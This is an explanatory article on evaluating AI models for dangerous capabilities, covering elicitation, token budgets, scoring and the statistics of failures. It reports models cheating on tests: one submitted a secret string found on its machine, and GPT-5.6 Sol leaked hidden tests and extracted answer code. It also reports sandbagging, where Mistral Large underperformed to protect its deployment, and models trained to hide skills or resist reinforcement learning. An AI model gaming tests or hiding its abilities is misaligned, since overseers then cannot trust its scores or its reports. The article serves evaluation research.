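One of Anthropic's transcripts shows how hard it can be to separate a test's flaws from a model's limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to attack a program on a server by exploiting a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations. The model had trouble connecting to the server, so it wrote its own copy of the program and tried its attack on that. It then searched the machine it was working on, found the secret string there in plain text, and submitted it after many more failed attacks.

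If the string hadn't been on the machine, the run would have failed, and the evaluators would have had to work out which of several things had gone wrong.

If the server was down, or the test environment blocked the connection, the failure doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. The evaluators should restore the connection and run the task again. They shouldn't count the failed run as a success, because nobody has seen the attack work on the real target.

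If the server was working and the attack failed because the model misunderstood the flaw, the failure came from the model, not the test. It counts in the score, provided the evaluators have made a good-faith effort to fix failures of this kind on the development set.

The model may also have understood the flaw but spent its budget building copies of the server instead of investigating the connection. Building a copy is often a good way to test an attack, so telling the model never to do it might help on this task but hurt on others.

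The model's own explanation doesn't establish whether the environment or the model's attack was at fault. At one point the model wrote that the server was running and that it could connect, though it may have meant its own copy of the server. At the end it wrote that it couldn't find or connect to anything at the given address. The evaluators could check more reliably by running a known working attack against the original server. If that fails, the environment is at fault. If it succeeds, they can run the model's attack under the same conditions and see where it goes wrong.

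The model submitted the right string without showing that it could attack the server. An automatic marker would accept the string, and that pass would overstate what the model had shown. Whether an evaluator recorded a pass or a fail, the result would be weak evidence of whether the model had the skill the exercise was meant to test.

### From 5% to 100%

The design of a test can hide much of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite the case of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 5% on a test of software exploitation in CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that Meta published in 2024. When Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the test with a scaffold called Naptime, the model scored 100%.

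In Meta's version, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single string that would exploit a flaw in it. The model wasn't allowed to write out any reasoning, and it couldn't test its answer and correct it. Naptime let the model browse the code, run Python scripts and examine the program in a debugger, in up to 16 steps. Naptime also checked automatically whether an attack had worked.

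Repeating Meta's test would not have revealed the ability that GPT-4 Turbo showed with Naptime. With the original prompt, the model's average score rose from 0.02 with one attempt to 0.20 with twenty, and all of its solutions were partial, earning half marks for an input of roughly the right length. With Naptime, it scored far above 0.20 with a single attempt at each exercise.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Meta's prompt didn't mention that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence that said so, the best score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

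The scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, which scored 0.21 with Naptime and 0.19 without it over twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand suggest that only a sufficiently capable model can use several tools in sequence, although they expected the extra sentence to help this model as well. On Meta's original test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.02 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.05, and nobody could have told from those scores that GPT-4 Turbo was capable of a perfect result.

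Glazunov and Brand quote Meta's conclusion that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. That may well have been true, and Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. But the program in the exercises always contains a flaw and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of the work on real software is finding the right place to look.

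In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) thinks that Meta's model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta was wrong to believe its tests had ruled them out. The low score was supposed to show that the model couldn't do the proxy task. But the model could do it when given suitable tools, so the test is no longer a reason to think the model was safe. Anyone defending Meta's verdict would need different evidence, such as failure on more realistic software.

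### Two scores for the same model

Stein-Perlman gives another example from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A model scores 0 for matching the reference solution it is given at the start and 1 for matching an expert's solution. He reports that Anthropic got 0.21 from an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a subset of the tasks, while METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24, so the difference between the two evaluators' scores was ten times the difference between the two models' scores.

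Anthropic ran a modified subset of four tasks and states that, because of differences in infrastructure, its scores "are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores". Stein-Perlman assumes the scores differ because of worse elicitation, though he allows that there may be a good explanation. For example, if one evaluator used slower hardware or stricter time limits, the scores could differ even with identical prompts and tools.

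Either explanation is a problem for a developer who wants to rule out a capability. If Anthropic's prompts or scaffold were worse, or if its infrastructure held the model back, its score understates what someone with a better set-up could get from the model. Anthropic's score would be more trustworthy than METR's only if METR's version of the tasks was easier in a way that a real user couldn't reproduce.

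The higher score of 0.51 might not have changed any decision, because it is only about halfway between the reference solution's score and the expert's. But with a pass mark of 0.4, Anthropic would have ruled the capability out and METR would not have.

### Running out of tokens

Evaluators limit the number of tokens a model can use because long runs cost money. Until late 2025, these limits usually made little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes experiments with the security company Irregular, explains that many older models soon got stuck, so a bigger budget mainly added to the cost. More recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Attempts at about 8% of AISI's tasks succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

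Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a model judged by the 10% pass mark in Gekker and colleagues' insider example would look safe at 2 million tokens but dangerous at just under 4 million.

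Many attackers can afford the extra tokens. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay far more in total because they need to run many tasks several times each.

In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

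A low budget does the most damage on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens needed to solve a task follow a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^a

The constant c sets the scale, and the exponent a was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. By this rule, a task that takes a person 20 times as long requires between 8 and 20 times as many tokens. An hour-long task requires millions of tokens. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million. An evaluator who allowed 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model. Individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend, but evaluators can use it to check in advance whether a budget is plausible.

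After a run, they can check whether more tokens would still have helped. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, calculate how quickly the score was rising when the budget ran out:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Let g be the gain, in percentage points, that a tenfold increase in the token budget would bring if the score kept rising at the same rate. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Then g is about 10, so 43% is a poor estimate of the model's limit. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, g was above 1 at 50 million tokens for all ten models they compared. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven earlier models on its two cyber ranges, also reports no plateau.

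A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit than one that is still rising, but the limit may still come from the test. A cap on the number of steps or a scaffold that loses earlier information can stop progress at any budget. A plateau can also mean that the model has little left to gain. On "The Last Ones", both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

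More tokens don't help equally in every field. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that evaluators already run with large budgets, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, barely improved beyond its usual 16,000 tokens.

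AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work. In the cyber tests, the model received feedback on whether it had succeeded and could keep trying if it hadn't. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. Repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't.

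An attacker breaking into a computer system can usually see whether an attempt has worked, so a cyber test that withholds this feedback could hide a serious danger. Someone who asks a model how to make a biological agent may have to spend weeks in a laboratory to learn whether the answer was right. A biology test with instant feedback would therefore exaggerate how much the model could help that person.

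### When a model cheats

With enough tools and time, a model may find ways to pass that the evaluators didn't intend. METR (2026) observed this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies not allowed in the task. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

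METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimate of the model's time horizon, this time at a 50% success rate, depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs:

| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
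| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Scoring the runs as failures treats a model that took a shortcut like one that couldn't do the task, even though it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available. Scoring them as successes credits the model with engineering work it didn't do. Leaving them out avoids both mistakes, but doing so left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

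METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. A developer who cited only the 11.3 hours would present a choice about scoring as if it were a limit of the model.

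How to score a run in which the model stole the answer depends on the danger the test is meant to rule out. If the worry is that the model could do long engineering projects, such a run provides almost no evidence either way. If the worry is that it could break into computers, extracting hidden source code is close to the skill in question, and scoring the run as a failure discards that evidence.

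Where possible, evaluators can close the loophole and run the task again. They can also state the rules more clearly, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task affect how often a model cheats. If the model then completes the task without cheating, the original failure did not reflect a limit of the model. If it fails, the evaluators have better evidence of a limit.

### Helping a model too much

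Evaluators who work hard to remove obstacles may overstate what a model can do. The risk is greatest when they count a spurious failure as a success without repeating the run. If they did this for every refusal, a model that refused all the exercises would get full marks, whether or not it could do any of them. A refusal leaves the ability untested, so rerunning the exercise with a helpful-only model is much more informative.

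An evaluator who corrects a mistake and lets the model continue can also inflate the result. In the power grid example, the model might get into the network but choose the wrong commands for the controls. If the evaluator supplies the right ones and the simulated power goes out, the evaluator is responsible for part of the success.

Whether such a correction is fair depends on the attacker in the risk model. Almost anyone can fix a badly formatted answer or tell a model to keep going, but only someone who understands industrial controls can correct the commands. AISI notes that malicious users differ in knowledge of the field, skill at eliciting a model's abilities and the computing power they can afford. A specialist might get past the wrong commands in minutes, while the same mistake would stop a data analyst. METR doesn't make this distinction in its categories, which it bases on how easy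 failures are to fix in general, not on who has to fix them.

A high score can also come from a flaw in the test. In another part of CyberSecEval 2, the model had to make a program crash, and Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many programs contained a check that was easy to trip and crashed them without the intended attack. When they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58.

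Failures caused by the test sometimes have only a small effect on the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrects the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. A better detection method found nine more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked them as incorrect without repeating the runs, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. The model might have answered some of those questions legitimately, so the new score could be slightly too low.

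Models can also succeed by recalling solutions from their training data. METR tells evaluators to look for specific evidence of this, such as long passages copied from a known solution, or a high score from a model that reasoned poorly on the task. A surprisingly good result isn't enough evidence by itself. If it were, a developer could dismiss its model's most worrying successes as memorised.

METR is stricter about discounting successes than about excusing failures, because a developer has more to gain from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. It recommends changing and rerunning a task only if the task has a clear bug, or if people who repeat it now find it significantly easier than the original human testers did.

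A false alarm is usually less serious than a missed danger, but a test can't rule anything out if evaluators give every model enough help to pass. They can limit this problem by publishing the scores with and without help, along with a list of the help they gave. If a model solves 10% of the exercises alone and 60% with help, readers can then judge how much of that help a particular attacker could provide.

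## Models that hide what they can do

Better prompts, more tools and a bigger budget help only if the model uses them. A sandbagging model can have all of these and still give a wrong answer on purpose.

Sandbagging can also make METR's method misclassify failures, because a model can fake the kind of misunderstanding that METR counts as a real failure. If the model also holds back on the development set, the evaluators' fixes will fail there too, and the failure will still be counted as real.

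Tice, Kreer and colleagues also count it as sandbagging when a developer deliberately makes its own model underperform (*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, 2024). A developer might want a low score to escape restrictions. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding how much its cars polluted (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Training can cause similar underperformance by mistake. For example, a developer might train a model to stop refusing but remove only the open refusals, so that the model answers badly instead (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

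Tice and colleagues got a model, Mistral Large, to hold back without telling it to. They gave it 30 school mathematics problems, told it to do its best, and had it read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. The model solved 66.6% of the problems, though it could solve all 30. In its reasoning on one problem, it wrote that a correct answer might put its deployment at risk. An earlier version of this set-up, by Meinke and colleagues, had the same effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1.

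The experiment shows that a model can have a skill, be told to use it, and fail because of something it has read about the consequences. It doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests, because the researchers wrote the note and made sure the model saw it.

### Training on worked examples

The standard check is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task. In the power grid example, evaluators would write full solutions to some of the hacking exercises, train the model to reproduce them, and test it on the rest.

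Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to bring that output closer to the demonstrations. Teaching a model to hack usually takes many examples, but a few may be enough to get a model that already can to stop holding back, just as a few are enough to stop a model refusing. A large jump in the score after a little training therefore suggests a hidden ability. If the score hardly changes, the model probably wasn't hiding much.

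The check can overstate what the model could do beforehand, because the examples may teach it something new. In a rule-out test, this causes only a false alarm.

### When the check works

In 2025 Clymer, the lead author of the six-step inability argument, examined what a developer has to show before relying on this check. The core of his argument in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* consists of three premises:

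1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Where the training signal penalises underperformance, training removes it.

If all three hold, the score after training should be close to the best the model would achieve in use. Clymer accepts that a little underperformance may remain, as long as the developer has a safety margin to cover it.

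A model that holds back on only a few tasks may never underperform in training. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. The model holds back on only one of them, colluding with other AI systems. If the developer splits the tasks at random, collusion has an even chance of ending up in the test set, in which case the model isn't directly trained on it. More tasks of each kind would reduce this risk, but good demonstrations are expensive.

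Developers may also deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. The more the two sets differ, the easier it is for a model to do well on one and badly on the other. Even when the tasks are identical, the model continues someone else's text in training and its own text in the test. Clymer thinks models may be able to notice this, and suggests building demonstrations that switch irregularly between the model's own writing and human writing.

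If the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do, training rewards the model for matching them instead of penalising it for underperforming. People can partly make up for this by spending a week on an example that an AI system would produce in five minutes. But the best approach for a model may be one that no person would use. On METR's research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to work like an expert could make it worse. Evaluators should therefore use the higher of the scores from before and after training.

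A model may also keep underperforming even when training penalises it for doing so. The developer may have too few examples, or the model may hold back so rarely that stopping would hardly improve its training results, although a single success on a dangerous task could change the risk assessment. Clymer also considers future models that learn on the job for a month at a time by updating an internal memory. Training on such long sequences may never settle on a good solution, so developers might have no way to bring out this kind of ability.

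Clymer also mentions that a model could interfere with the training process itself. He considers this speculative and expects it would require highly advanced abilities.

### Why reinforcement learning proves less

Evaluators can't always produce good demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues point out that for open-ended work such as research, there may be no example answer to copy. If evaluators can recognise a good answer, they can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward.

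The difficulty is that the model can learn only from what it tries. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm gives each attempt a value:

A = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive value more likely and attempts with a negative value less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Suppose the model makes eight independent attempts at each task. If it succeeds 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of at least one success to reinforce, but if it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is less than 1%.

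A model that has a skill but avoids using it during reinforcement learning will show the same flat learning curve as a model that lacks the skill. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in this way on tasks in biosecurity and AI research. Further reinforcement learning did not restore the hidden skills, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly did. Simple monitors of the models' reasoning or actions could also detect that they were holding back.

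Greenblatt and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in models they had trained to hide certain skills. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but it did worse on mathematics when the models' visible performance was very poor. Those models produced too few good solutions for training to reinforce.

Clymer thinks overseers can often get around this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. This works when the overseers know a good strategy, but it helps less when they turned to reinforcement learning because they didn't know what a good solution would look like. Success after reinforcement learning still shows that the model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence of inability than failure after training on good demonstrations.

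### Signs that a model isn't holding back

A developer may be able to skip special training if it can show that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer suggests three signs: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

In 2025 he thought that models were barely capable of the necessary reasoning. Developers of leading models can no longer rely on that limit. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models can reason explicitly about avoiding good attempts in training if they know enough about how that training works. The models did so more often when they found this information in their working environment than when the researchers put it in their instructions. However, they mostly lacked the tendency to act on such a plan. A developer who relies on the lack of that tendency is no longer making a pure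 inability argument.

A score well below the trend would be suspicious, but many abilities improve too unevenly for a low score to be strong evidence of sandbagging. The pattern of results across tasks is more promising. If a model holds back on only a few tasks, its poor results there may stand out, and if it holds back on many, its developers are more likely to train the habit away while trying to improve the model. But evaluators can spot an odd pattern only if they know what a normal one looks like, which is hard because AI models already fail at some things that people find easy.

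A score well below chance on a multiple-choice test is another sign of sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this method from psychologists, who use it to check whether patients are faking memory loss. Somebody who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 is so unlikely by chance that the person almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when *Below-Chance Blindness* tested small models told to underperform, the models tended to pick options in a particular position instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that scores near 25 may therefore still be sandbagging.

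Evaluators can also check whether a model does worse when it believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier studies found that frontier models can recognise some tests and behave differently in them. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect. The model first answers harmless questions without any notice about their purpose. The researchers then repeat the ones it got right, with a notice presenting them as a dangerous capability evaluation. A drop in the score suggests sandbagging.

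Scores would drop somewhat even without the notice, because a model that gets a question right four times in five will miss some of the selected questions the second time. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the plain version too for comparison. The method also measures a tendency to sandbag, not the ability that a model might be hiding. It works because the questions look harmless without the notice, whereas a model could recognise an exercise in attacking a power company as dangerous even without it.

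### Models locked with a password

To find out whether fine-tuning uncovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to see what each model could do, then tried to recover that performance without it. The check has to exclude the password because, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, an evaluator who knew the password wouldn't need the check.

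For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one locked subject also helped recover performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, worked less well. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own best, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which weakens the conclusions from those tests.

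In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of recovering hidden skills from password-locked models, including putting example answers in the prompt and training the model not to refuse. Jang and colleagues report that methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues made the test harder by building a model from which brief training recovered far less than it did from earlier models, although longer training did undo the sandbagging.

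### AISI's auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models were hiding capabilities, but evaluators of a real model don't know whether it is. AISI and its partners therefore ran a game in which one team had to identify the models that were. The red team, whose job here was to fool the evaluators, prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless they received a password. The other three had no hidden capabilities, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, to make them look suspicious.

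The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations per test. The table gives the blue team's estimated probability that each model was a sandbagger.

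| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a copy of a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Without training the models, the blue team was right about only one of them, Oak. It said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar imitated a weaker model so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to the odd habits of other models, so the blue team didn't rely on them. Yew made the mistakes a small model ordinarily makes, which looked suspicious because the blue team expected more from a large one.

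After training on a single demonstration, Cedar scored higher than it had with its password, which revealed that it had been hiding its ability. But the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because honest models can improve with training too. Baobab's score on difficult science questions, for example, rose by 10 percentage points.

The blue team also changed its mind about Oak, which it had judged correctly at first. It didn't have time to train Oak on hacking exercises, so it trained Oak on other tasks. Oak's hacking score didn't improve, and the team took this as a sign of honesty. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 points. A developer who wants to rule out that its model could help attack the power grid could make the same mistake by training the model on general programming and then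 testing it on hacking. The demonstrations have to come from the kind of task on which the model might hold back.

Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point rise must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging. The demonstration may, for instance, have shown Oak how to approach the exercises. The size of a rise is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

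The result is better for an inability argument than two out of five suggests. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, but a developer who wants to rule out a capability only needs to know how well the model performs once training has removed any sandbagging. Training on a single demonstration of the right task removed it in both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing sandbagging, which may be easier than detecting it. They also warn that one blue team and ten models, including those from an earlier practice game, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

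### Adding random noise

Tice and colleagues tested a check that requires no demonstrations. They added small random changes to a model's weights and measured whether it got better. Random damage should rarely improve an honest model by much. In a model that sandbags, it may disrupt the holding back before it destroys the skill. They measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the model's accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy it reaches at any noise level. The researchers told several models to underperform and tested them on standard sets of questions. The noise raised accuracy significantly in all 17 combinations of model and question set. On one broad set of questions, for example, Mistral 7B had a ratio of 1.52 when sandbagging and 1.06 otherwise. Noise also restored Mistral Large, the model that had read the developer's note, to a perfect score on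 the 30 mathematics problems.

In one of the 17 results, the model scored below chance, which is a possible sign of sandbagging. When Tice and colleagues told Phi-3-medium to get science questions wrong, its ratio was above 10. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. It was avoiding the right answers, so whether a sandbagging model scores below chance may depend on the model and on the wording of the instruction.

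Noise was much less effective in AISI's tests. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't. In the earlier experiments, one honest model had reached 1.14. With differences this small, evaluators would struggle to tell sandbagging from chance. Tice and colleagues had warned that noise helps only if it disrupts the sandbagging more than the skill, and that this might happen less often on harder tasks. Evaluators learn something if noise raises a model's score, but they can conclude little if it doesn't.

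### Built sandbaggers and natural ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that researchers built to underperform, and a model that came to sandbag by itself might respond differently to training. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a natural sandbagger's behaviour might depend on its circumstances in complicated ways. They add that their locked models had received special training in the hidden skills, which may have made those skills easier to bring back. To see how much the method of locking matters, they trained some very small models from the start to depend on a password, instead of adding the lock afterwards. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data.

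Natural sandbaggers could also be easier to detect than models trained to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues point out that Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about when to hold back, because the red team had trained the habit into them. A natural sandbagger might have to work out a plan in writing, as Mistral Large did, and evaluators could read it.

Building a model to misbehave may also damage it in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested models that other researchers had built to have traits such as secret loyalties, though none was a sandbagger. It found that many followed instructions less well than the originals. One used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Commenters disputed how much this shows, and one of the models' developers replied that they had been trained to answer without reasoning. Such damage is less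 of a worry for password-locked models, because their performance with the password shows that the hidden skill is intact.

Clymer takes the objection seriously but thinks a varied set of models built to sandbag would largely answer it. On his account, sandbagging depends on a line of reasoning that a little training can remove, whatever caused it. If that is right, the check should work on many different kinds of sandbagger, and each new kind it works on supports the theory. He thinks a developer with a well-motivated theory needs less experimental evidence than one without.

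The results so far mostly fit his prediction, at least for training on good demonstrations of the right task. But his reply supports only the premise that training removes the underperformance it penalises. Oak's hacking score didn't change because the blue team had trained it on the wrong tasks, and training on Llama 7B's demonstrations fell short because the demonstrations were poor. Either problem could arise with a natural sandbagger, even if better training would easily remove its sandbagging.

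A comment in the discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models built to represent the worst case, which needn't be realistic, from models built to resemble naturally occurring ones. If the check worked on a true worst case, developers could rely on it without knowing what natural sandbaggers are like. Password-locked models aren't a true worst case, since Taylor and colleagues think they may be easier to unlock than real sandbaggers.

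Clymer also points out that such experiments can only show whether training recovers performance up to a level the researchers already know. With a password-locked model, they can compare the result with the model's score when it is given the password. A developer testing a new model has no such figure, and so can't be certain, if the score stops rising after training, that the model couldn't score higher.

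## How much a run of failures can show

When a model fails a proxy task, the probability that it has the dangerous capability goes down. How much it goes down depends largely on the miss rate, the probability that a capable model fails anyway. Weak elicitation and sandbagging raise the miss rate, and so does running only a few attempts, because a capable model can fail them all by chance.

### Updating on a failure

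Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is capable, and let m be the miss rate. If incapable models always fail, Bayes' rule gives:

P(capable | failed) = pm / (pm + (1 − p))

Suppose evaluators start with a 30% probability that a model has the capability. Out of 100 such models, 30 would be capable and 70 would not. With a miss rate of 20%, 6 of the capable models fail along with the 70 others, so 6 of the 76 failures, or about 8%, come from capable models. With a miss rate of 50%, 15 capable models fail, and their share of the failures is 15 out of 85, or about 18%.

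The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If evaluators think a model is 70% likely to be capable because its predecessor came close to passing, a failure with the same 20% miss rate lowers their estimate to 32%. A developer who reports a failure without a starting probability hasn't shown how likely the model is to be dangerous.

The formula also shows why an easy test can be better for ruling out a capability. Suppose half of the incapable models pass an easy test, but only 2% of the capable ones fail it. If the starting probability that a model is capable is 30%, then an average of 0.6 capable models and 35 incapable ones fail for every 100 tested, so a model that fails has a 1.7% probability of being capable. The test also produces many false alarms, because the other 35 incapable models pass.

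In practice nobody knows the miss rate. Evaluators can estimate it by running the test on models they know to be capable, such as password-locked ones, but those may not resemble the model they are worried about.

A single failure is also ambiguous because most interesting tasks require several abilities at once, as *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) points out. An agent that fails to find a hidden reward in a 3D environment, for example, may not understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight, or it may just be bad at navigating. The paper infers which abilities an agent has from its pattern of results across many tasks, and tries this on 68 entrants to a competition for simple AI agents and on 30 synthetic agents. In the power grid example, the same approach might distinguish a model that can't exploit flaws from one that loses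 track of long exercises.

### Ten failures under one scaffold

If a capable model fails half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails ten in a row is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1%. Ten failures would reduce a starting probability of 30% that a model is capable to 0.04%.

But attempts usually share a prompt, a scaffold and an automatic marker, and a fault in any of these can spoil all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the scaffold has a fault that makes success impossible, such as a tool that never returns its output. The miss rate after n attempts is then:

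m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ

The table shows how the two cases diverge, starting from 30%.

| Attempts, all failed | Probability of capability if the scaffold certainly works | Probability of capability if it may be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 7.9% |

After ten attempts, further runs under the same scaffold add almost no evidence, because a capable model would realistically still be failing only if the scaffold were broken. Evaluators would learn more by switching to another scaffold. If the new one also has a 20% chance of a fatal fault, independently of the old one, ten failures under each reduce the probability that the model is capable to 1.7%. The reduction is smaller if the same team built both scaffolds and repeated a mistake.

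Five attempts at each of 20 exercises produce 100 results, but five failures at one exercise are little evidence of how a model would do on exercises of another kind. AISI describes evaluation data as nested, with repeated attempts grouped within exercises and exercises within fields. It warns that conventional analysis of such data can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

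### The upper bound after no successes

Evaluators can also ask how high a model's success rate could be, given that it has never succeeded. If the rate is s, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for s gives the 95% upper bound:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
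| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. The 26% bound from ten failures means that a model with a higher success rate would fail all ten attempts less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 26%, which would also depend on how likely different rates seemed before the test. The bound applies only to attempts under the same conditions, so a thousand failures with a broken scaffold tightly bound only the success rate with that scaffold.

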